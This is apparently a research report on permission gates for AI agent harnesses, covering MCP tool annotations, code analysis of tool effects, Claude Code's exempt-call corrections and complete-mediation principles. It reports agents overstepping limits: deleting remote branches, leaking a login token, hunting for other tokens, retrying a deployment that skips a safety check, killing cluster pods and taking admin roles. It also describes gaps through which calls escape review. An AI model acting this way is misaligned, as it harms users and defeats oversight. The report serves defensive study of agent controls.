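Two studies in 2026 counted tool annotations on servers in the official MCP registry. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted every server in the registry that its publisher hosts online. Of 9,234 addresses, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They recorded the annotations without calling any of the tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that users install on their own computers. Afsar drew 400 at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing any that failed. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools.

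| Sample | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all responding servers | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random sample | 58.8% |
| Afsar, hand-picked servers | 41.5% |

The largest publisher accounts for 45% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census and sets all four fields on every one. Without that publisher, the census comes much closer to Afsar's random sample. The remaining difference could reflect the different kinds of server. Afsar's hand-picked set included reference servers and popular ones, which are more likely to have annotations, so a survey of well-known servers would overstate coverage. Even the protocol's own example server, which developers use as a model, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until the maintainers accepted olaservo's (2026) January proposal, *feat(everything): add tool-level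 annotations to get-annotated-message*.

In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some tools. Authors therefore seem to decide about annotations for a whole project at once, perhaps by applying a template. The largest publisher in the census labelled most of its tools read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This combination, which the search tool would also have, appears on 39.9% of all tools in the census, but on only 7.3% when that publisher is excluded.

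Only 3.1% of the tools in the census are labeled destructive, which is the most relevant label for a gate. Authors set destructiveHint on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning.

### How often the labels are right

Neither count measured whether the labels were accurate. Trofimov and Novikov state that they recorded what servers declare, not how the tools behave. Yao and colleagues came closer, because they compared labels with code. They used a program to search 1,000 code repositories from the registry for tools that might be destructive, meaning tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models then read the code of 366 of the flagged tools and judged 269 to be destructive. Two people checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models in 51 of the 56 cases they were sure about.

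Yao and colleagues then asked what would happen if every harness followed the protocol's defaults and prompted for any tool without a safe label. In 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a harness, the call would still run without approval, because the tool's author had labelled it read-only or non-destructive and the server had no confirmation step of its own. All the harnesses behave alike in this scenario, so the figure is in effect the share of destructive tools that would run without approval because of a false label.

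The true share is probably higher. The program flagged tools partly by looking for destructive labels, so it was more likely to miss tools whose authors had mislabelled them. When the researchers added an estimate for the destructive tools it had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6%. However, the human checkers thought that some of the actions the models classified as destructive were reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Removing those would cut the number of destructive tools by about 12%.

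These figures give the share of destructive tools that are labelled safe. None of the three studies reports the share of tools labelled read-only that do something harmful, which is the figure that matters for a gate that exempts read-only tools. Yao and colleagues' definition of destructive also largely excludes disclosure, so the search tool would probably count as correctly labelled in their data even when it sends out a customer's address.

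False labels matter less than they might because few harnesses use the labels. Yao and colleagues examined 41 harnesses, and a destructive label made no difference in 39 of them. Seven of the 39 already prompt the user before ordinary MCP calls, and the other 32 have no approval step by default. They confirmed this for several harnesses with a test server whose deletion tool was correctly labelled as destructive. The programming agent opencode and four software kits deleted a note without asking the user, while Codex showed a prompt.

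If the 25 harnesses that are finished applications followed the defaults, the share of pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also see many more unnecessary prompts. For tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Most of these tools are harmless but have no label to show it. Treating unlabeled tools as risky therefore works well only if developers label their safe tools, and they have little reason to do so while most harnesses ignore the labels.

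### Deriving effects from code

A harness could avoid relying on the author's word by examining what the tool's code does. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype of this approach at Brown University. It works as follows:

1. The tool's developer runs an analyser over the code. The analyser doesn't execute the tool. It follows every path that execution could take and looks for operations that affect the outside world, such as writing a file or opening a network connection.
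2. The analyser produces a synopsis, a short list of which inputs can reach which effects.
3. The server sends the synopsis to the client when it connects. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the policy for that call and allows, refuses or restricts the call.
4. If the client restricts the call, it sends limits along with it, such as a folder that the tool must stay inside. Small sandboxes in the tool's code enforce these limits at run time.

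The developer has to add the sandboxes and could forget one, so a second pass of the analyser checks that every effect is sandboxed and that the tool's code cannot alter the limits.

The researchers illustrate this with a tool that writes text to a file. They added a feature that reports usage statistics, including the size of the text, over the network, and left it out of the tool's description. The synopsis shows that the text can affect both the file system and the network. If the user is working on confidential code and the policy forbids network access, the client refuses the call.

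The file's location is usually unknown until the tool runs, so the analyser has to treat the tool as able to write anywhere. If the client relied on the analysis alone, it would refuse every call under a policy that permits writing only in the project folder. The sandbox solves this by checking the actual path when the tool writes.

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on a real server for programming tools, using three scenarios. In the first, an agent saves a key to a file and edits the shell's start-up file. The second involves confidential code and the hidden statistics, and in the third the agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key. Each scenario has one version in which the agent and tools do what the user intended and another in which something goes wrong. The researchers recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku models, then replayed them under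 four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the intended edit to the start-up file because such edits are usually a bad sign. It permitted network access, so it did not stop the key and the statistics from being sent out. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also blocked the intended file writes.

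Six cases that the researchers designed themselves can show that the method works in principle, but can't give an error rate. The test also assumed a source of correct policies for every call. In the third scenario, for example, the policy already reflected whether the file contained a secret. Finding that out is a large part of the problem in practice, and the researchers leave it to other systems.

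The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where the analyser would need more cautious assumptions and would reject more harmless calls. The analysis also stops wherever the tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. If the server runs on someone else's computer, the client needs proof that the running program matches the code the analyser examined, and that proof requires special hardware or a similar mechanism.

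For the web search tool, the synopsis would show that the query can reach the network, which the read-only label leaves out. The prototype can then limit which internet domains the tool contacts. Its policy could allow searches through the search company's domain or forbid them once the session contained private data. Because the prototype does not check what the tool sends, the policy could not block a query that included the customer's address while allowing a harmless one.

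## What vendors moved out of the exempt class after release

Harness vendors, like tool authors, have labelled calls too generously and later revised their own labels. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which lists the changes in each version of Claude Code, is a dated record of such revisions.

If Claude Code starts to ask about a call that it used to run without asking, Anthropic has presumably decided that the old label was too generous. The change doesn't show that the old label did harm, and the release notes rarely mention an incident. They also don't count the calls that ran before a correction or show how many wrong labels remain. For several releases in 2026 the only entry is "bug fixes and reliability improvements", so some corrections may be missing. The amount of detail about Claude Code reflects how much Anthropic publishes, not how its labels compare with those of other vendors.

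### The incidents behind auto mode

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and gives three examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

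It also adapts five cases from the log to illustrate what the classifier should block. One is the "cancel my job" case. In the others:

- A user asked for old branches to be cleaned up, and the agent issued a command to delete every remote branch that matched a pattern.
- An agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.
- An agent tried to post a script to a code-sharing site so that it could get help with debugging.
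- A deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them, and it expects all five cases to reach the classifier. Four of the cases would clearly change or publish something. The fifth, the search for tokens, mostly involves reading files and settings, which harnesses tend to exempt.

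Anthropic later described three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, it responded to a request for read-only billing access by choosing a role with full administrative control.

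The gate examined all of these calls, so they are weak evidence about exempt calls. The set of real overeager actions that Anthropic uses to test the classifier has the same problem. Each action in it was either denied by an employee during the session or flagged by someone afterwards. Nobody has a chance to deny an exempt call, so a harmful one could enter the set only if someone flagged it later.

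### Reads that can reveal something

Mistral's Vibe Code and Claude Code both treat reads as harmless, with some exceptions. Vibe prompts the user for .env files and also for .envrc files, which can hold similar settings. For paths outside the working directory, users can replace the prompt with a refusal, and the agent then receives an error and keeps working. Mistral doesn't say when or why it adopted these rules, so they may have been part of the original design.

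Before September 2026, Claude Code's auto mode let the agent read almost any local file the user's account could open. On 1 September, Anthropic added a prompt before the first read outside the working directory. Users can allow all such reads from then on, block them all, or refuse one and be asked again next time. Four weeks later, Anthropic added an option to allow one read without deciding about later ones. If the user blocks all such reads, Claude Code's file tools reject them in every later session, whatever the permission mode.

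A file's location and name only roughly indicate what it contains. Claude Code prompts the user about a harmless manual in another folder but not about a password file inside the project. Vibe's file-name check catches the usual password files but misses a password in a file with an ordinary name.

Some web requests also look like reads. Claude Code's classifier allows read-only web requests by default. Since 1 September, however, it has blocked requests for the credentials that a cloud provider issues to the machine, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. A few days later, Anthropic began to treat a link to a public diagram site as an upload if its address contains the diagram's content. The classifier no longer approves such a link unless the user asked for it.

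Anthropic also narrowed the set of shell commands it treats as read-only. In July 2026 it removed some uses of a command that identifies file types. In October it removed a program that checks Python code and more forms of *ps*, and in November it removed some uses of a command that locates installed programs. The notes usually don't give a reason for the change. Security advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe other commands that harnesses had wrongly treated as safe.

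A broader change on 23 September affected sessions in which Anthropic's servers run the classifier. In those sessions, shell commands that are read-only or confined to the sandbox also wait for review, and Claude Code blocks any that the classifier flags. Reads through Claude Code's own file tools still skip the classifier. Anthropic doesn't explain this change either, but it may have been made partly because exempting commands saves less in these sessions. Anthropic says the server checks actions as part of the requests that the session already makes to the model, so Claude Code doesn't need to send a separate request to a classifier.

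### Edits that change how other programs behave

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control. This works for most source files, but restoring a file doesn't undo what another program did while the changed version was in place. If an agent changes a package manager's settings so that it downloads the project's libraries from a different source, the user can restore the settings later, but any libraries already installed from that source will still be there.

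After editing source code, an agent normally has to issue another command to run the program, and the gate can review that command. But many settings files take effect without another tool call, for example when the user next opens a terminal, so the edit may be the only step the gate can review.

Claude Code's list of protected paths has grown to cover more of these files. In June 2026 Anthropic added a prompt before edits to several of the shell's start-up files and to Git's settings for the user's account, because such edits could "lead to unintended command execution". On the same day it added a prompt to acceptEdits, the mode that approves file edits automatically, before edits to build tool configuration files that can cause code to run. In October Claude Code's file tools began to prompt before editing the local copy of an organisation's settings, which control what the harness allows.

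The list now names about a dozen directories and nearly forty files. It also covers session-specific files, such as a settings file the user supplied at launch. Anthropic includes the folder of any plugin loaded at launch because Claude Code reloads and runs the plugin's code whenever a file in it changes. Anthropic makes exceptions for some files the agent writes as it works, including its plans and memory notes.

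Users can't remove this protection with an allow rule in their settings. When Claude Code prompts for permission to edit its own configuration folder, the user may be able to allow further edits there, but only for that session. The bypassPermissions mode permits edits to protected paths without a prompt.

In July Anthropic added a rule against tampering with session transcripts, the files where Claude Code records what happened, along with information it adds for its own checks. The agent can still read these files. Since October users have also been able to stop the file tools from writing outside the working directory in every mode.

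Version control also can't restore work that the user never committed. In June, Anthropic added a rule blocking several Git commands that discard such work, unless the user asked to discard it. The rule made the classifier stricter about commands it could already review and left ordinary project edits exempt.

### Allow rules that cover more than their authors meant

A user who gets tired of approving test runs might write a rule that allows every command starting with *python*. The rule would also allow any other Python program, so auto mode suspends it, along with rules that allow every shell command.

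Auto mode also suspends rules for commands that run scripts through a package manager, for launching subagents, and for a tool called Monitor. Anthropic leaves the user's settings files unchanged, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suspending the rules therefore protects users only while the classifier is available to review the commands.

Anthropic had warned that its list of rules to suspend would be incomplete, and the list omitted Monitor. This tool runs a command in the background, such as one that follows a log file, and tells the agent what it finds. The command runs in the shell, so it can do anything other shell commands can. Until version 2.1.236, released in August 2026, a rule that allowed the whole tool let these commands run without review in auto mode.

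Anthropic made two more corrections to how it treats Monitor. In October it changed the conditions that decide when a hook runs, so that they match Monitor's commands the same way they match ordinary shell commands. In November it applied users' general shell rules to the persistent server connections that Monitor can also use to watch for events. These changes may have come later than those for the shell because the name "Monitor" suggests observation.

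Other corrections narrowed what a rule matches. In April 2026 Anthropic added an exception, listed as a security change, that stops a general allow rule for *find* from covering file deletion. In October it fixed rules for outside tools that could match a second server whose name began the same way as the intended one. These fixes apply automatically, although a command that used to run may now bring up a prompt.

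Since August, Anthropic's Claude Code has warned at startup about shell rules with a wildcard before the part of the command that specifies the operation, because the wildcard also matches options inserted there. These rules still apply unless the user changes them.

Users also create allow rules by choosing "don't ask again" in a prompt, often without seeing the pattern Claude Code will store. In August, Anthropic changed these prompts so their wording always matches what the new rule would cover. If Claude Code can't display the contents in full, it no longer offers that option.

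### Messages between agents

A message to another agent changes no files, so a gate that checks only for changes might treat it as harmless. But the recipient may have tools of its own. If one agent tells another to clear the stale jobs from a cluster, the recipient may cancel several jobs on the assumption that the user wanted this.

In early June 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that messages from other sessions no longer carry the user's authority. Agents now refuse permission requests in such messages, and auto mode blocks them. Later that month, the classifier began to review subagents before they start. Anthropic described this as closing a gap that let a subagent request a blocked action without review.

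Until version 2.1.222, released on 4 August, the classifier did not review messages before the agent sent them. Later that week, Claude Code sessions gained the ability to message one another, as Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced. Messages could then travel much more widely, which may explain why Anthropic added the review when it did, though the company doesn't make the connection.

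The classifier reviews messages between agents, but Anthropic allows them by default when the agents are working together in the same session. The review lets the classifier detect when a message does something more, such as passing on private data.

Several related changes clarify the source of a message. Since July, notices about background tasks have included a statement that no human has provided input, so that the agent doesn't act on an approval that nobody gave. In September, Anthropic began labeling subagents' results as subagent output, so that text in them isn't mistaken for the session's own instructions. Subagents also began returning their reports through a dedicated tool call, which the classifier reviews.

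### Corrections that Anthropic withdrew

Some of the stricter rules blocked too much ordinary work. On 13 August Anthropic extended its permission checks to another way shell commands read files, but it withdrew the change the next day and promised a narrower version.

Soon afterwards, Claude Code began to apply users' rules against reading certain files to the arguments of shell commands. The aim was reasonable, since a user who forbids the agent to read a folder probably doesn't want it to do so through the shell either. But a rule against reading a project's build folders also blocked the command that builds the project, in every permission mode. Anthropic reversed the change on 3 September. Twelve days later it reversed another change, which had denied some harmless build commands because the permission checker couldn't analyse them, and Claude Code went back to asking the user about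 those commands. A command's text is often poor evidence of which files it will read, so checking the text more strictly can produce false positives without reliably protecting the files.

A disclosure check had a similar history. On 3 November, Claude Code began prompting users before a web or shell call sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic limited the check to one kind of shell command so other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop for a prompt.

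The exempt class has also grown. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped prompting for read-only commands that use wildcards in file names. In November it exempted tool calls made by mods, which are plugins that can alter how Claude Code works. These calls no longer trigger a prompt, even if the user has written a rule requiring one, although rules that forbid a call still apply. Counting only the corrections would therefore give a misleading picture of how much the gate covers.

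Anthropic has changed more than once who decides whether to allow the most destructive deletions, such as a command to delete the user's home directory. In mid-July it extended the user prompt for these commands to cover more complicated forms. About a week later it gave the decision in auto mode to the classifier. By late September Claude Code was asking the user again and denying the command if nobody answered within two minutes, so that an unattended session could continue with something else.

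The check that recognises these deletions covers only certain commands, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some of those. An ordinary allow rule can approve a command that the check misses. Anthropic therefore advises users not to rely on the check in place of a sandbox, whose limits apply whether or not Claude Code recognises the command. A sandboxed command can still delete the working directory.

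## What complete mediation requires, and what it implies for partial checks

Anthropic has corrected Claude Code's exempt class one command, path or tool at a time. By the early 1970s, people who secured shared computers had found that they couldn't tell when they had finished by fixing holes one by one. So they asked what a check would need to rule out a kind of harm altogether. Part of their answer, complete mediation, also helps show which exemptions an agent harness can safely allow.

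### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. Its machines could keep strangers out, but they couldn't restrain someone who had an account and could write programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of permissions. The table lists how each user or program may use each item, such as by reading or writing it.

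The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A system can suspend the check for some programs, but Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. He gives the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The program relied on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check turned off. With its supporting software, the supervisor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, so it could not itself count as an adequate checking mechanism.

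Anderson also doubted that attacking a system could show that it was secure. Every team he knew of that had tried to break into the computers of the period had succeeded. If a team had failed, he argued, the system's security would have remained unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill.

### Complete mediation and related principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", which resembles Anderson's second requirement. The principle also applies while a system starts up, recovers from a failure or undergoes maintenance. It requires a foolproof way to identify who made each request.

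A system can save time by storing the result of a check and reusing it. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about this, because the user's authority may have changed since the check. In a harness, an allow rule stores a user's decision about one command, perhaps made months earlier, and it still applies if the script behind that command has changed. A vendor's list of read-only commands also stores old decisions, made by whoever examined each command before the release.

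Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to permit it, which covers cases nobody has considered. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Docker Agent's balanced mode follows the principle by asking about unknown calls, but the Cline SDK runs any tool that has no policy.

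Claude Code combines the two kinds of list. A shell command must be on a list of permitted commands to count as read-only, which is safer than listing the prohibited ones. But within each entry, the exceptions are a list of prohibitions. The entry for *find*, for example, permits the command except when it deletes files, so a risky option that nobody thought of would stay permitted. Several of Anthropic's corrections in 2026 fixed gaps of this kind by removing particular uses of commands already on the list.

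Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish three kinds of violation: someone can release information without authority, modify it, or prevent other people from using the system. A read-only label covers only modification. A tool with that label can still release information, as in the web search that sent out a customer's address, or prevent use, as when a command ties up a shared machine without altering a file.

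Saltzer and Schroeder don't treat their principles as absolute rules. If a design violates one, they recommend reviewing it until the designer has dealt with the resulting trouble or shown that it is unimportant. This allows exemptions that someone can justify. In practice, designers have often gone without complete mediation. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation "failed to thrive".

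### Did Linux check every access?

Linux developers added authorisation hooks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. At each hook, the kernel calls a security module, which decides whether an operation may go ahead. The developers placed the hooks by hand and needed to find out whether they covered every operation on sensitive objects such as files and network connections. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) tested this.

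The researchers used CQUAL, a tool that analyses source code without running it. They labelled each sensitive object "unchecked" where a function first obtained it, and a hook changed the label to "checked". Any function that read or altered such an object had to receive a checked one. CQUAL then followed the function calls and reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach code that required a checked one.

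It reported 524 errors in four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, but the researchers showed that at least one flaw was exploitable. The kernel authorised an operation on a file, then looked the file up again before carrying out the operation, with no guarantee of getting the same file. Later kernel versions included a fix. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw, because the two look-ups normally return the same file.

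In other places, Linux checked once and then relied on the result. A program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading the file after the permissions had changed, even though a hook checked every ordinary read. The developers replied that the check on each read was optional, and the documentation now explains the difference. When the kernel saved a crashed program's memory to a file, a hook checked the creation of the file but not the writes that followed. A hook would have checked each of those writes if a user's program had made them.

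To reduce the false alarms, the researchers made their own exempt list of functions that touch a sensitive object only to initialise it or to count how many programs are using it. Exempting these functions cut the errors from 524 to 126. The researchers had to identify the functions by hand, and they caution that someone must confirm with each new kernel that the functions still do only what the list assumes. Each exemption therefore depends on a claim about the function's effects that may no longer be true after the kernel changes.

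The analysis also left out global variables, which account for less than 2% of the sensitive objects, and could miss an unchecked object stored inside a larger structure. Even without any errors, it wouldn't have proved that the hooks covered everything.

### Is a fixed list of safe tools enough?

A fixed list satisfies complete mediation in one sense, because the harness consults it on every call. But Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete mediation, in which some check comes before every operation, from complete authorisation, in which the operation has passed all the checks it needs. Before Linux removes a file from a directory, for example, it must check that the program may enter the directory, write to it and remove that file. Checking only that the program may enter the directory would provide complete mediation without complete authorisation.

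A list of tool names can fail in the same way. The user's policy is about effects on particular objects, such as a file or a job on the cluster, but a harness using the list checks only the name of the tool the model requested. Rules about arguments help, but only with effects that can be determined from the arguments.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts tool calls with system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, which have a precise format and specified side effects. A tool's side effects are undeclared, and the model interprets its purpose from ordinary language. An agent might call *delete_records* with a wildcard because it took "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. The platform therefore has to classify calls itself, for instance by whether they are reversible.

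Anderson's rule about suspended checks is even more demanding. If a tool runs without review, it becomes part of the security apparatus, and somebody has to protect it from tampering and verify that it does only what the exemption assumes. This is feasible for a file-reading tool built into the harness, but harder for a Unix command with dozens of options. The user can rarely do it for a server that another company runs, since the company can change the code at any time. A user who exempts one of that server's tools because of a read-only annotation in effect adds the whole server to the software they have to trust.

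Several tools may also produce the same effect. *Metis* (2026) points out that these tools can pass through different checks, and concludes that developers need to report which paths to an effect their gate covers. Such reports require careful counting. An earlier version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system for agents, claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The revised version withdraws that claim, counts 59 paths and finds checks on 43 of them.

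A list of tools can be enough if the tools themselves limit what the user can do. Anderson thought the Air Force could run a secure query system on an otherwise insecure machine if users had access only to the queries and couldn't write programs. This would still require trusting the people who built the system. An agent with a few narrow tools is in a similar position, but once it has a shell, the tool's name indicates little about what a call can do.

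### When an exemption is sound

Saltzer and Schroeder show why access is hard to trace by asking, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering requires checking whether O'Hara has permission to open the file, and also whether he could change the file's permissions or change who is allowed to change them.

By the same reasoning, a gate that checks only some calls enforces a property only if no exempt call, alone or in sequence, can violate it.

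In a real session, exempt calls are mixed with calls that the gate has approved. To deal with the mixture, call a state of the session secure if the property holds and no sequence of exempt calls, however long, could break it from there. Two rules then protect the property:

- The session starts in a secure state.
- The gate approves a call only if the call doesn't break the property and leaves the session in a secure state.

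An exempt call can't move the session out of the secure states. If it did, some sequence of exempt calls after it would break the property. Adding the first call to the front of that sequence would give a sequence of exempt calls that breaks the property from the earlier state, so the earlier state wouldn't have been secure. The second rule ensures that approved calls also keep the session secure. By induction, the property holds throughout the session.

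Suppose a project contains a file with a password. Reading the file sends the password only to the model, and a web request is harmless while the agent has read nothing secret. If both are exempt from checks, the session is insecure from the start, because the two calls together can disclose the password. If only reads are exempt, the session can start in a secure state, but the gate then has to block any web request that contains the password.

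The second rule assumes that the gate judges correctly, and a classifier with any false negatives will sometimes violate that assumption. The argument also assumes that nothing else acts on the agent's work without passing the gate. For example, a build server that runs whatever arrives in a repository has to count as an exempt call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the related point that mediation is complete only if isolation ensures the agent has no other way to act.

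### Three properties and the exemptions they tolerate

Whether an exemption is sound depends on what the user wants to protect. If the user wants nothing outside the project to change, a harness can safely exempt file reads, provided the tool can only read. It can also exempt edits inside the project if no other program acts on the edited files without a further check. Many programs act on such files, which is why Claude Code protects Git's folder and similar paths. When a command later runs ordinary source code that was edited under the exemption, the check on that command must take the edit into account.

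Shell commands can skip review without violating complete mediation if something else confines what they change. In Codex's default preset, a command skips review, but the operating system still checks each of its writes against the sandbox's limits and blocks network access. This protection doesn't cover outside tools or commands that an allow rule releases from the sandbox. It also ends when the user runs the edited project outside the sandbox.

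A rule that no secret leaves the machine allows fewer exemptions. File reads can be exempt only if the harness checks every route out of the machine and those checks take account of what the agent has read. By default, Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive what the agent has read, so when it reviews a web request, it may have no evidence that text in the request came from a password file. Web searches can't be exempt if the agent has access to secrets, because the query leaves the machine. Exempting project edits is a problem if the agent copies a password into a source file and the user later publishes the file without noticing.

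Many harnesses break the letter of this rule as soon as the agent reads a secret, because they send the file's contents to a model running on a provider's servers. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that sits outside the agent, treats the connection to the provider as internal and assumes that the provider doesn't help an attacker. Many companies would accept that assumption, but it weakens the property to say only that no secret goes anywhere except to the provider. Running the model locally removes the need for the assumption.

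A yes-or-no permission is poorly suited to secrets. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs access to a key to upload software to a server, but should send the key only to that server. In principle, a system could label the key and track the label wherever the data goes, but nobody yet knows how to track labels precisely through a language model. The system has to assume that everything the model produces carries the labels of everything the model has received, so it soon treats all the output as secret.

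Another option is to withhold the secret from the agent, so that an exempt web search can't disclose it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a temporary agent for each task that starts with no personal information. A filter checks every request the agent makes for data, not only the first, and releases as little as the task requires.

Under the third property, that no production job is cancelled, the agent can list jobs without review if the harness can tell a listing from a cancellation. Shell commands that can reach the cluster can't be given a general exemption. Messages to other agents also need review if a recipient could cancel jobs.

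The cluster may be the best place for this check because it records who owns each job. If the agent's account can list jobs but not cancel them, the harness no longer has to distinguish the two commands. This applies least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which gives each program only the permissions it needs. However, the agent then can't cancel the user's own stale job either, unless the user grants permission.

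A restricted account protects the cluster's jobs only if the agent can't get access to a more powerful one. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching for other access tokens. Reading a file doesn't cancel a job, but it can expose a token that permits cancellation. Exempting file reads from checks is therefore safe for the cluster only if the agent can't read such a token, or if a later check would stop the agent from using it.

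| Exempt calls | Nothing outside the project changes | No secret leaves the machine | No production job is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | Sound if the tool can only read | Sound if checks on every route out take the reads into account | Sound if the agent can't find and use a token that permits cancellation |
| Edits inside the project | Sound if nothing acts on the files without a check | Sound if someone checks the files before publishing them | Sound if no automatic system applies the files to the cluster |
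| Shell commands in a sandbox that blocks the network and outside writes | Same condition as for edits | Same condition as for edits | Same condition as for edits |
| Web searches | Sound if searching changes nothing that matters | Unsound if the agent has access to secrets | Sound if the search tool can't reach the cluster |

Most of the entries depend on conditions that concern the rest of the system more than the exempt tool itself. A vendor can't verify all of these conditions when it writes a list of safe tools, because it doesn't know which build servers, accounts and other agents the user has.

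### Does enforcement have to be deterministic?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that agents can't be secure without deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text, such as a web page, in a single stream, and nothing in the stream proves where a passage came from. An attacker can imitate whatever wording a defence uses to recognise genuine instructions, even if the defence is a classifier that reads the same stream. Training can make successful attacks rare but can't rule them out, so a guarantee has to come from a component outside the model.

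In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies each one, and separate code carries out the allowed ones. They state as a theorem that if the checker is correct and covers every action, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. Because the theorem assumes complete coverage, it gives no guarantee for a gate that exempts some of the relevant actions.

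A guarantee requires a deterministic check on the effect that the user cares about. A list of tool names is deterministic, but a wrong entry gives the same wrong answer every time. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to authorisation. Their design wouldn't stop a user who is allowed to send email from sending something harmful.

Their argument applies less directly to Claude Code's classifier, because Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input. But the agent has read those results, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that whatever a model does with data reflects the influence of that data. Hostile text can therefore still affect the commands that reach the classifier.

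Checking every call doesn't have to keep an agent from getting work done, because a gate can examine every call and let nearly all of them through. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes this point by separating mediation, which means being present at a step and evaluating it, from enforcement, which means stopping or changing the step. When the gate does intervene, it can refuse the call, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite an argument or refer the decision to a person.

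Checking harmless calls also provides information for later decisions. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential content may lose permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session, although either step would be acceptable alone. A gate that checks only the calls it might block has no record of the read. This is a reason to record file reads even when they don't need approval, and to give the record to whoever reviews the next web request.

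*AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a prototype that checks system calls, defines mediation more strictly. The prototype must intercept and evaluate a call before the kernel acts, so that a denied operation never takes effect. The difference matters for irreversible actions such as sending an email. Observing the email as it leaves may help with the next decision, but it can't reverse the sending.

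A more serious difficulty is that exact rules can't always express what the user wants. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Each request needs a new policy, which the system has to infer from a sentence or two when the agent's context may already contain hostile text.

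Hempel and colleagues found that agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks when the monitor blocked every effect that its written policy couldn't approve, compared with 82.7% without any defence. Letting a language model decide the uncertain cases restored the lost task completion without a measurable increase in successful attacks. This is evidence against requiring exact rules for everything, though a low attack rate in a benchmark doesn't guarantee security.

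Bhattarai and Vu accept that their approach will sometimes block legitimate actions. They set a target of fewer than 5% wrongful blocks but haven't tested whether their design can meet it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability requires protection that people can use routinely and correctly. Users who lose half their completed tasks to a check are likely to turn it off.

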